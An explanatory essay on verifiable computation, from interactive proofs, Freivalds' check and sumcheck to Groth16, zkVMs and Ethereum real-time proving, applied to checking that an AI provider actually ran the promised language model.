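# What Verifiable Computation Systems Teach About Checking Untrusted AI Work

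## What it means to check a computation without redoing it

Verifiable computation is the study of how a weak computer can check the work of a much more powerful, untrusted one with far less computation than redoing the work would take. The theory dates from the 1980s. Cryptocurrencies now rely on it to protect large sums of money, and researchers have begun to apply it to the output of AI models.

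*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes running Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on a laptop with an eight-core processor, 30 GB of memory and no separate graphics card. A reply of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) took close to an hour. Llama 4, with 400 billion parameters, would not run at all. The laptop's owner can send the prompt to a company with bigger machines, but receives only text in return. The company might have used a smaller model, cut the prompt short or returned a stored answer to a similar request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists these among the substitutions that save a provider money and leave no visible trace in the reply. Running the model again would show whether the company had made such a substitution, but the laptop cannot do that.

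Maverick has the server return the text along with the results of the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the model's arithmetic. The laptop compares random combinations of those results with figures it can derive with little computation from tables, which anyone can prepare in advance from the model's public weights. It computes the small remaining steps itself. The laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens a second with Llama 4 this way, and its owner learned that the reply was Llama 4's output.

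### Prover, verifier and soundness error

The server here is the *prover*, the party that does the work and tries to convince others that it did so correctly. The laptop is the *verifier*, which checks the claim with far less computing power. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) describes a server that may be deceptive, or merely buggy or inept, and a good check works the same way in each case.

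Walfish and Blumberg (2013) describe the general problem in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. The verifier sends a program *p* and an input *x*, and the prover returns an output *y* and claims that *y* = *p*(*x*). Checking this claim should take the verifier less work than running *p*, should work for programs in general, and should not assume that the prover follows the protocol. Walfish and Blumberg contrast this with the usual practice in computer security, where a spam filter, for example, depends on assumptions about what spam looks like. In verifiable computation, the designer specifies only correct behaviour, and any departure from it fails the check. This is a large advantage when the prover is more capable than the verifier, because nobody has to anticipate how the prover might cheat.

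A check of this kind needs two properties. *Completeness* means the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover proves it honestly. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects a false claim, except with a small probability, called the *soundness error*, that the designer can state in advance.

An example from 1986, which O'Donnell retells in *A history of the PCP Theorem*, illustrates both. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points turns one into the other. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different, and the graphs are too large for the verifier to compare. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover, who must name the graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a strong enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled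 copy gives no information about which graph was picked, so any prover, however powerful, has a 1/2 chance of being right. One round therefore has a soundness error of 1/2, and *k* independent rounds have an error of 2<sup>−k</sup>, which is below one in a trillion after forty rounds.

The verifier needs only a coin toss whose result the prover cannot see, and it never learns how to tell the graphs apart. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) observed in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* that, in such protocols generally, the verifier need not trust or even know the machine it deals with, so long as it trusts its own coin tosses. The verifier can still err, but Goldreich (2008) notes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that the probability of error has an explicit bound and shrinks with repetition.

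The soundness error is the chance that a false claim gets accepted. This differs from the chance that an accepted claim is false, since if a prover submits only false claims, every claim that passes is false, however few pass. A prover who can keep trying will eventually get a false claim accepted, so designers have to allow for repeated attempts. Song caps the chance that a provider ever succeeds over the whole life of a service at 2<sup>−40</sup>, allowing it 2<sup>64</sup> attempts.

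### Faithful execution and correct answers

All of these guarantees concern *faithful execution*, the claim that a given program *p*, run on a given input *x*, produced the output *y*, or *y* = *p*(*x*). But most people who ask a language model a question want a *correct answer*, meaning an output that is right or good, whatever program produced it.

A proof that a language model was run correctly does not show that its answer is right. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built a system with which a server can prove that a published model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt, exact to the last bit. The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that this version of Qwen2.5-32B correctly answers 81.8% of MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A server that runs it exactly as promised will therefore get more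 than 2,500 questions wrong, and could attach a valid proof to each of those answers. Sable's soundness error, about 2<sup>−103</sup>, does not prevent this, because the model did give those answers and the verifier has no false claim to reject.

A sound check will also reject a correct answer if the provider quietly substituted a cheaper model to produce it. And a run can be faithful but still go wrong. Song notes that FlashProve-Next does not protect against, among other things, outside tools giving the model false information or the model cutting its reasoning short.

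Whether a faithful run gives the right answer depends on the program. If a program that adds up account balances has no mistakes, running it faithfully gives the right total. If it has a mistake, every faithful run repeats it. Walfish and Blumberg point out that running a computation on several machines cannot help when the fault lies in the program's logic. Proving that one machine ran the program faithfully cannot help either. For a medical question or a research plan, no program defines the right answer. A proof of faithful execution can show which model produced advice on either, but not whether the advice is good.

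Some checkers do examine the answer itself. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software that accepts a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a proof assistant could check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's model Claude produced in 2026. That proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University.

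Galois's *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems among the other things people have verified with such tools. In each case, someone first had to write down in the formal language what counted as correct. Mathematicians can do that for a theorem, and engineers can often do it for a compiler. It is much less clear how to do it for most of what people ask of an AI system.

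### Four families of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence that a computation was run faithfully, and they differ mainly in what the verifier has to assume. With a *succinct proof*, the prover attaches a short mathematical proof that anyone can check quickly, and the guarantee depends only on cryptographic assumptions. Maverick's check is similar, but its server sends a long stream of intermediate results instead of a short proof. *Challenges by rivals* require at least one honest participant. In a protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), two servers run the same model, and if they disagree, the verifier can find out which is right in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the model's size. *Re-execution or sampling* means repeating all of the work or a random part of it. Repeating it on other machines assumes that the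 machines don't all fail in the same way. Sampling assumes that errors are common; if one result in a million is wrong, a hundred random checks have only about a one in ten thousand chance of finding an error. *Trusted hardware* is a chip that produces evidence of which code it ran, so the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, its firmware and its resistance to tampering.

Approaches that avoid proofs are old and require comparatively little computation, while proofs were infeasible for a long time. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, compares proofs with replication and trusted hardware and notes that a proof, if feasible, would not need their assumptions about faults.

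### From theory to deployment

Two 1985 papers, one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and one by László Babai, independently introduced the *interactive proof*, in which the verifier asks the prover random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues compared it to a lecture. A proof in a book has to answer every possible question in advance, but a lecturer only has to answer the questions people ask, which makes some things much easier to prove.

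For four years, most specialists thought that interaction added only a little to ordinary written proofs. Researchers overturned that view in a series of emails in the last weeks of 1989. Adi Shamir sent the last one on 26 December, completing the proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers an interactive proof can establish to a verifier with modest computing time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody expects to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE in any reasonable time, but a weak verifier can check the answers. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, who worked on these results, wrote soon afterwards that the power of interactive proofs had gone unrecognised until then.

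*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) had the stated practical aim of finding fast, general ways to check computations. It described a single reliable PC overseeing a group of supercomputers that ran "possibly extremely powerful but unreliable software". If the prover writes out its work in a suitable error-correcting code, in which any single mistake spreads through the whole text, the verifier can detect a mistake by reading a few random places. In 1992 this line of work led to the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which shows that a prover can rewrite a proof of any length so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of its bits. According to O'Donnell, that number was at first rumoured to be about a million; later refinements reduced it to three. The theorem became famous for showing that even approximate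 solutions to many problems are hard to find, and its origin in checking computations drew less attention.

The early proof systems were not usable in practice. Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, but producing one was impractical. Walfish and Blumberg wrote in 2013 that PCP-based proofs would have taken trillions of years to generate and check, and more bits to store than there are atoms in the universe. The 2015 version of *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* changed the trillions to thousands, which suggests that such estimates were rough. Interactive proofs were also impractical because the honest prover needed exponential time.

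Cloud computing revived interest in the subject. In *Delegating Computation* (first published in 2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave an interactive proof whose honest prover runs in polynomial time, so an ordinary server could act as the prover. The verifier's running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. Other theorists found more efficient ways to use PCPs, and by 2013 several groups had working systems, some with a compiler that turned a program in a familiar language into code for the prover and the verifier. Trillionfold speedups over the naive versions were common. Even so, Walfish and Blumberg judged that none of these systems was practical enough for its inventors to raise venture capital.

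The first large market was cryptocurrency. Zcash, which launched in 2016, uses succinct proofs to let people pay each other without revealing the amounts. Each payment carries a proof that the sender owns the coins and that the transaction creates no new money. *Rollups*, which came later, run many transactions away from the main blockchain, the shared ledger that thousands of computers keep, and post only the result, which either comes with a proof or is open to challenge. The most recent development is the *zkVM*, which proves instruction by instruction that an ordinary program ran correctly, so developers don't have to translate each program into equations by hand.

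Blockchains suit the technique partly because every computer on the network normally repeats every transaction, so one short proof replaces all that repeated work. They also suit it because a ledger's rules are themselves a program, so a faithfully executed payment is correct unless the program has a bug. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) predicts that proofs of AI computation will be most useful in similar conditions, where an output triggers a valuable transaction and rerunning the model would cost too much.

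Blockchains also test proof systems harshly, because anyone can submit a proof anonymously and a program pays out if the proof passes. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) describes Tornado Cash, a service that makes payments hard to trace. A user deposits a token with a secret, and later withdraws a token by proving that the secret belongs to some deposit, without revealing which. If the service accepts a false proof, someone who deposited nothing can take other people's money. Few academic prototypes faced attackers with such a direct reason to look for mistakes, and much of what attackers and auditors found is public. The paper collects 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 in systems that use succinct proofs. Some were in the theory of the proof systems, but developers' most characteristic difficulty was translating a program into equations without leaving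 one out.

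## How a short proof is made and checked, and what it costs

A verifier can check some computations with little computation of its own, without translating them into equations. The standard example is matrix multiplication, for which Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check in 1977. Later, more general methods use the same idea of comparing two large objects at a random place where they would probably differ if they were not equal.

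### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose a prover has multiplied two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C*. To check that *C* = *AB*, the verifier tosses *n* coins to get a vector *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Br*). It also computes *Cr*. It accepts if the two vectors are equal and rejects otherwise.

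If *C* is right, the vectors always agree. If *C* is wrong, *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *D<sub>ij</sub>r<sub>j</sub>* plus terms that do not involve *r<sub>j</sub>*. For any outcome of the other coin flips, the two possible values of *r<sub>j</sub>* give values of this entry that differ by *D<sub>ij</sub>*, so at most one of them can be zero. A wrong matrix therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

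Some wrong matrices do pass half the time. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A prover who returns 51 instead of 50 passes when *r* is (0, 0) or (1, 0), and fails when *r* is (0, 1) or (1, 1).

For *n* = 10,000, the schoolbook method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³, or a trillion, multiplications and about as many additions. One trial of Freivalds' check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3*n*², or 300 million, multiplications. Twenty trials take 6 billion, about 170 times fewer than the schoolbook method, and a wrong product passes all twenty with probability at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million.

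The verifier can lower the chance of error by drawing the entries of *r* from a larger set of numbers. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives this chance as at most one divided by the size of the set. With about 2<sup>61</sup> numbers to choose from, a single trial has an error below one in 10<sup>18</sup> and takes about 3,000 times fewer multiplications than redoing the work. The prover does no extra work because the answer *C* is itself the proof. Maverick's laptop uses the same kind of comparison to check a server's matrix products.

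But this works only because multiplying a matrix by a vector takes much less work than multiplying it by another matrix, and most programs have no such shortcut.

### The sumcheck protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised a more general tool, the *sumcheck protocol*, during the work that led to IP = PSPACE. It lets a verifier check a prover's claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones. A polynomial in *v* variables has 2<sup>*v*</sup> such inputs, so without the protocol, the verifier would have to add about a trillion values for forty variables. With it, the verifier needs only forty short exchanges with the prover and one evaluation of the polynomial.

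As an example, we can use the polynomial *g*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>) = 2*x*<sub>1</sub>³ + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, with arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. Because 97 is prime, the remainders form a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division follow the usual rules. The protocol depends on the fact that, in any field, two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most *d*, agree at no more than *d* points.

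In this example, which Thaler also uses, the eight inputs give the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the true sum is 12. An honest prover claims 12 and then proceeds as follows.

In round 1 the prover leaves *x*<sub>1</sub> as an unknown, *X*, and adds up *g* over the four settings of the other two variables. It sends the result, 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1, to the verifier. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at 0 and 1, gets 1 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 12. It cannot yet tell whether the prover sent the right polynomial, so it picks a random number, say 2, and evaluates the polynomial there, which gives 69. The prover now has to show that the sum of *g*(2, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>) over the remaining inputs is 69, which is the same sort of claim as before with one variable fewer.

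In round 2 the prover leaves *x*<sub>2</sub> as the unknown and sends *X* + 34. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to the required 69. The verifier picks 3, where the polynomial's value is 37. In round 3 the prover sends 5*X* + 16. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, which add up to the required 37. The verifier picks 6, where the polynomial's value is 46. No variables are left, so the verifier computes *g*(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 itself and accepts because the two values match.

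Suppose a dishonest prover claims 13. It cannot send the true polynomial in round 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 12, so it has to send a different one, such as 8*X*³ + 3*X* + 1. The table shows what both provers send when the verifier gives them the same random numbers.

| Step | Honest prover, claims 12 | Dishonest prover, claims 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: polynomial sent | 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1 | 8*X*³ + 3*X* + 1 |
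| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Value at the random number 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Round 2: polynomial sent | *X* + 34 | 3*X* + 34 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 34 + 37 = 71 |
| Value at the random number 3 | 37 | 43 |
| Round 3: polynomial sent | 5*X* + 16 | 11*X* + 16 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 27 = 43 |
| Value at the random number 6 | 46 | 82 |
| Verifier computes *g*(2, 3, 6) | 46, accepts | 46, rejects |

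The dishonest prover passes every check until the last. Each false polynomial commits it to another false claim, and the final claim is about a single value of *g*, which the verifier can compute.

A cheating prover escapes only if a random number falls where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. From then on its claim is true and it can answer honestly. In round 1 both polynomials have degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than 3 of the 97 points. In rounds 2 and 3 the degree is 1, so they agree at no more than one point in each round. The soundness error is therefore at most 3/97 + 1/97 + 1/97 = 5/97, or about 5%. The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise, the prover could send one of degree 96 that agrees with the true polynomial everywhere except at 0.

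A 5% chance of error is too high to stop a determined cheat, but it shrinks as the field grows. With the same polynomial and a field of about 2<sup>128</sup> elements, it is 5/2<sup>128</sup>, roughly one in 10<sup>38</sup>. Thaler notes that practical systems often use fields of between 2<sup>128</sup> and 2<sup>256</sup> elements, so each number takes 16 to 32 bytes. For forty variables of degree 3, the prover would send 160 numbers, or about 2.5 KB at 16 bytes each. The prover's work can stay within a constant factor of the work needed to compute the sum.

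Many computations can be written as sums of this kind. For example, suppose someone claims to know how many settings of a logical formula's variables make it true. The formula becomes a polynomial if we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "*y* and *z*" with *yz*, "*y* or *z*" with *y* + *z* − *yz*, and "not *y*" with 1 − *y*. The polynomial equals 1 on every setting that makes the formula true and 0 on the rest, so its sum over all settings is the number that make the formula true. The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum uses sumcheck to check a circuit one layer at a time. *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* states that sumcheck underlies the succinct proofs with the fastest known provers.

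The prover's claim often involves data that the verifier does not have, such as a secret key or a record of the computation's intermediate steps. ZKProof (2020) explains that sumcheck alone does not make the proof much shorter than this data, and that there is strong evidence no interactive proof can. Researchers got around this limit by adding cryptography, which gives protocols called *arguments*. In an argument, proofs of false claims exist, but finding one should take more computing power than any prover has.

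### From a program to equations

Most systems that produce succinct proofs begin by translating the program into a *circuit*, a set of equations over a finite field. Suppose a program computes *y* = (*a* + *b*) · *c* · *d*. Its circuit needs one equation for each multiplication:

- *u* = *c* · *d*
- *y* = (*a* + *b*) · *u*

On the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate value *u* is 12 and the output *y* is 36. The full list of values, 1, 2, 3, 4, 12 and 36, is the *trace* of the computation. If the prover claims an output of 37, no value of *u* satisfies both equations. So claiming that the program produced a certain output amounts to claiming that some trace containing that output satisfies every equation.

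The circuit's size depends on what the program does. *Pinocchio*, by Parno, Howell and colleagues, described an early system in which additions and multiplications by known constants added almost nothing to the circuit, so the number of other multiplications determined its size. This suits arithmetic better than comparisons and operations on individual bits, because numbers in a finite field have no natural order. To compare two 32-bit numbers, a circuit typically splits them into bits and uses an equation such as *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 to force each bit to be 0 or 1. Pinocchio's circuit for SHA-1, a function that scrambles a short message in a few microseconds or less, had 23,785 multiplications.

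Loops and memory cause further trouble. A circuit has a fixed size, so the early compilers had to know in advance how many times each loop would run. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* describes two ways to handle memory. In a system named Pantry, each access to memory required the circuit to evaluate a cryptographic hash function, which made it tens of thousands of times more expensive than a basic arithmetic operation. TinyRAM avoided this by building a circuit for a simple processor and repeating it once for every step of the run. It could handle any program in the language C, but the circuits were orders of magnitude larger. Today's zkVMs follow TinyRAM in proving the work of a processor, and much faster provers have made the extra size tolerable. (The "zk" stands for *zero-knowledge*, the property that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.)

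### Committing to the trace and checking it at random

Reading the whole trace and checking every equation would take a verifier as much work as running the program. To avoid this, the prover writes the trace in an error-correcting code, as in the 1991 work of Babai and colleagues.

Polynomials provide such a code. Working modulo 11, the list 2, 1, 1 gives the coefficients of the polynomial 2 + *x* + *x*², and the encoding is the polynomial's values at the eleven points from 0 to 10. Changing the last number in the list to 0 gives the polynomial 2 + *x*. The two lists differ in one place out of three, but their encodings differ in ten places out of eleven, so a verifier that checks one random place will probably find a difference.

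The prover must fix the encoding before it learns which entries the verifier will check. It does this with a *commitment*, usually built in one of two ways. The simpler way uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string that looks random. The prover hashes each entry of the encoding, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier later asks for an entry, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash from each round of pairing, so the verifier can recompute the final hash and compare it with the one it received. For an encoding with a million entries, the prover sends about twenty neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes. To change an entry after committing, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a good hash function.

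The verifier still has to check the equations without going through them one by one. To make this possible, the prover combines the trace into a polynomial *p*. Each equation has a designated point, where *p* equals the difference between the equation's two sides. In the example above, *p* would equal *cd* − *u* at one point and (*a* + *b*)*u* − *y* at another. If all the equations hold, *p* is zero at every designated point, so it is a multiple of a known polynomial *t* that is zero at exactly those points. The prover shows this by supplying the quotient *h*. The verifier picks a random point *s* and checks that *p*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) · *t*(*s*). If even one equation fails, no polynomial *h* makes the two sides equal for every *s*, and they can agree at only a few points in a very large field. One comparison therefore replaces a million, provided the prover committed to polynomials of limited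 degree. Hash-based systems need a separate test for this, usually FRI, in which the verifier looks at many more random entries.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far, the verifier has had to send random numbers during the proof. That is impractical for a blockchain, where thousands of computers must check the same proof, some of them years later. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces each random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point. The prover can compute these hashes without the verifier, and anyone can later recompute them and check the whole proof.

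The prover must not know a question before it has given the preceding answer. In the sumcheck example, if the dishonest prover who claims 13 knows that the first random number will be 2, it can send 8*X*³ + 34*X* + 34. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 76, which add up to 110, or 13 modulo 97. The value at 2 is 166, or 69 modulo 97, the same as for the true polynomial. The prover can then answer honestly from that point on, and the verifier will accept the false claim.

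Thaler points out that hashing only the round number would allow this cheat, because the prover could compute all the questions at the start. When the hash covers the polynomial, any change to the polynomial also changes the question. The hash must also cover the statement being proved, and some deployed systems have failed because their developers left it out.

Even when done correctly, the transform gives a cheating prover one advantage. In a live exchange, the verifier sees every failed attempt, and each one takes time. At one attempt a second, a billion attempts would take more than thirty years. Without a live verifier, the prover can privately try different opening messages until the hash produces a question that lets a false claim pass. In the example modulo 97, a few dozen tries would probably be enough. Thaler estimates that an error of 2<sup>−60</sup> may be adequate for some live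 exchanges, but modern computers can compute 2<sup>60</sup> hashes. In 2020, computing nearly 2<sup>64</sup> hashes with graphics cards cost about $45,000. The usual recommendation for proofs without a live verifier is therefore that a forgery should take at least 2<sup>100</sup> or 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which engineers call 100 or 128 "bits of security".

### Groth16 and hash-based proofs

Groth16, which the cryptographer Jens Groth published in 2016, produces very short proofs by choosing the random point *s* in advance and hiding it. Someone picks *s* and publishes keys containing numbers derived from it. Each number is disguised by an operation on an elliptic curve that nobody knows how to reverse. The prover can use the keys to compute disguised versions of *p*(*s*) and *h*(*s*) without learning *s*. The verifier uses an operation called a *pairing* to check the product without removing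 the disguise.

This procedure is the *trusted setup*. Whoever picks *s* can, if they keep it, divide *p*(*s*) by *t*(*s*) as ordinary numbers and present the result as *h*(*s*), even when no such polynomial exists, and the verifier cannot detect this. Many people therefore usually contribute to the secret, so that a forger would need all of their shares. Groth16 also needs a new setup for each circuit. Other systems, including PlonK and Marlin, can use one setup for every circuit up to a certain size, but Thaler puts Marlin's proofs at about four times the length of Groth16's, and the prover must do more work.

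Hash-based systems have no secret of this kind. Their verifiers choose fresh random points for each proof (or derive them by hashing), and their security rests on the hash function. Thaler considers them plausibly safe against quantum computers, which would break the elliptic-curve cryptography that Groth16 relies on. But each random entry the verifier reads comes with its own chain of hashes, which makes the proofs long. Thaler puts FRI-based proofs at close to 100 KB with a slow prover and several hundred KB with a fast one. A Groth16 proof is three points on an elliptic curve, which would take 128 bytes on the curve Pinocchio used.

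Checking is fast in both cases. A Groth16 verifier computes a few pairings, whatever the size of the program, and does a little work for each public input. A pairing took about a millisecond on a 2013 laptop. A hash-based verifier computes many hashes, and its work grows slowly with the size of the program.

The difference in length matters more when the verifier is a program on a blockchain. The Ethereum blockchain charges for computation and data in units called "gas", and a simple payment costs 21,000 gas. Under its 2019 fee schedule, the four pairings in a Groth16 check cost 181,000 gas, about as much as nine payments. Posting 100 KB of data costs around 1.6 million gas under the same schedule, before any checking.

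Many systems combine the two. A hash-based prover first produces a long proof quickly. A second prover then uses Groth16 to produce a short proof that a verifier would accept the long one, and posts only the short proof. Thaler gives the rollup Polygon Hermez as an example, and notes that the combined system again depends on a trusted setup and loses the hash-based proof's likely resistance to quantum computers.

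### What proving cost in 2013

Parno and colleagues tested Pinocchio in 2013 on one core of a laptop. Every proof was 288 bytes. The table lists some of their measurements, with the ratio of proving time to the time of a plain run.

| Computation | Plain run | Proving | Checking by anyone | Proving ÷ plain run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1,000 × 1,000 matrix times a vector | 12.4 ms | 0.9 s | 58.9 ms | 73 |
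| Polynomial in five variables | 12.9 ms | 711.6 s | 12.7 ms | 55,000 |
| Product of two 110 × 110 matrices | 15.5 ms | 1,127.8 s | 882.2 ms | 73,000 |
| SHA-1 of a short message | under 0.05 ms | 15.7 s | 11.1 ms | over 300,000 |

Three of these programs take about the same time to run, but proving them takes from under a second to nearly nineteen minutes. The program with a fixed matrix is quick to prove because multiplying by a known constant adds almost no proving time, and only 1,000 of its multiplications add a significant amount. The program with two unknown matrices has 1.3 million that do. A program's running time is still a poor guide to how long its proof will take.

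Checking a proof was much faster than producing it, but not always faster than running the program. Anyone could check the product of two matrices in 882 ms, whereas multiplying them took only 15.5 ms. Reading the inputs and outputs took up much of the 882 ms. A verifier who had kept the secret from the setup needed only 15.4 ms. The setup for this circuit also took about five minutes, which is worthwhile only if the verifier checks the same program many times.

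Parno and colleagues presented Pinocchio as the first general-purpose system whose checks could take less time than running the program. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* gave a more sceptical assessment, based on reimplementations of six systems run on faster hardware. An optimised program multiplied two 150 × 150 matrices in 5 ms, while a Pinocchio check took 12 ms. None of the systems beat that baseline, and the paper notes that those reported to beat their baselines had been compared with very slow ones. Pinocchio's check was faster than a program that used exact arithmetic and took 50 ms, but the verifier had to run tens of thousands of instances before the time saved made up for the setup. Ginger, a system from the same period, needed 4.5 million instances. The paper called these systems "basically toys" and named the prover's overhead as the largest problem.

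### Proving Ethereum blocks in 2025 and 2026

The best public measurements of today's provers come from Ethereum. Its computers add a block of transactions every twelve seconds. If a prover could supply a proof within that time, they could check it instead of repeating the transactions. In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025), a non-profit organisation that supports the network's development, set out what it meant by such *real-time proving*:

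- a proof within 10 seconds for 99% of blocks
- hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kW
- at least 128 bits of security
- proofs of at most 300 KiB, with no trusted setup
- open-source code

The power limit is based on the electricity supply of an ordinary house. The Foundation wanted people to be able to run a prover at home, so that the network would not depend on a few data centres.

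In May 2025, Succinct announced SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM that proved 93% of a sample of 10,000 Ethereum blocks in under twelve seconds each. It ran on 200 Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’* reports that the average time was 10.3 seconds and that the software ran sumcheck on the graphics cards. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that a later version proved 99.7% of blocks in under twelve seconds and 95.4% in under ten, with only 16 of the newer RTX 5090 cards.

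In December 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reported for the Ethereum Foundation that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost by a factor of 45, and that zkVMs proved 99% of blocks within ten seconds on the target hardware. That same month, Ethproofs (2025), which runs a public dashboard of provers, reported smaller improvements, a factor of 5 in time and 15 in cost. Both sets of figures show a large improvement within one year, and they probably differ because they start from different baselines.

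*Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports the newest figures, from July 2026. A preview of the zkVM OpenVM 2.1 proved 7,200 consecutive blocks, about one day's worth, on four RTX 5090 cards. Proofs took 5.0 seconds on average, and 99% took no more than 9.7 seconds. With sixteen cards, the average fell to 2.4 seconds. The four-card run used about 20 card-seconds of processing per block, compared with about 2,060 for SP1 Hypercube in May 2025. Some of that hundredfold drop comes from better cards, but most of it must come from better software.

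These are the developer's own measurements of software that Sun advises against using in production. The proofs are under 300 kB, within the Ethereum Foundation's limit, but they have 100 bits of security instead of the 128 it asked for. The averages also leave out worst-case blocks, which the Foundation tests too because a block that takes too long to prove could stop the network from reaching agreement. Pinocchio's SHA-1 result showed that an operation can be quick to run but very slow to prove, and an attacker could fill a block with such operations.

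### Who pays

Proofs of whole Ethereum blocks now take milliseconds to check, on hardware as cheap as a Raspberry Pi, according to *Scaling the L1 to Gigagas with Real-Time Proving*. Proving the blocks is now practical but still takes far more work than running the transactions. An ordinary Ethereum node reruns a typical block's transactions in well under a second, without a graphics card. The four graphics cards in Sun's test each ran for five seconds, and each can do far more arithmetic per second than a node's processor. As a rough estimate, the prover does thousands of times more arithmetic than the program it proves.

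Dollar prices for proofs are harder to find. In April 2025, the company ZKCloud announced that it was proving Ethereum blocks for $0.50 to $2 each, according to Aligned Layer's *The year of zkVM real-time proving*. At 7,200 blocks a day, proving the whole network would cost between $1.3 million and $5.3 million a year. The cost today is probably much lower, given the progress since then.

On a blockchain, one prover does this work and everyone else does less. A rollup's operator pays for the proof and for the gas to check it, and recovers both from its users' fees. The arrangement for Ethereum's own blocks is not settled. Whoever assembles a block might also prove it or buy the proof from a specialist. If proving takes *k* times as much work as running the transactions, a proof reduces the network's total work only when more than *k* computers would otherwise have repeated them. Ethereum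 may well have fewer computers than that. The proof is still useful because it lets the network process larger blocks without requiring every participant to buy a faster machine.

A single customer who sends work to a cloud provider bears the full overhead of a proof. Parno and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a small company, computing in the cloud is about 60 times cheaper than computing locally. They took this as a rough upper limit on the overhead such a customer should accept, but the overhead for most of their programs exceeded it a thousandfold. The customer may still want a proof if a wrong result would be very damaging or if they cannot run the program locally.

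But some programs take much less work to prove than others. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* reports that, for certain regular computations, Thaler's refinement of the interactive approach reduced the prover's work to 10 to 100 times that of running the program normally. One of these computations is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

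## Checking that a language model was run as promised

A language model's run consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so proving it should add less overhead than proving most other programs, and by November 2026 it did. The best systems took roughly 40 to 95 times as long to prove a model's run as to carry it out, compared with a rough estimate of thousands of times for Ethereum blocks. That overhead is still large for a company that answers millions of requests a day, so several groups check only a random sample of the work.

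### What the customer cannot see

Without telling its customers, a provider can use a smaller model, shorten the prompt or return a stored answer. According to Song, it can also store the weights at lower precision or skip some of the model's layers. It can shorten the model's reasoning or replace the hidden instructions that precede each prompt. If a small model drafts the text and the large one is supposed to check it, the provider can leave out the check.

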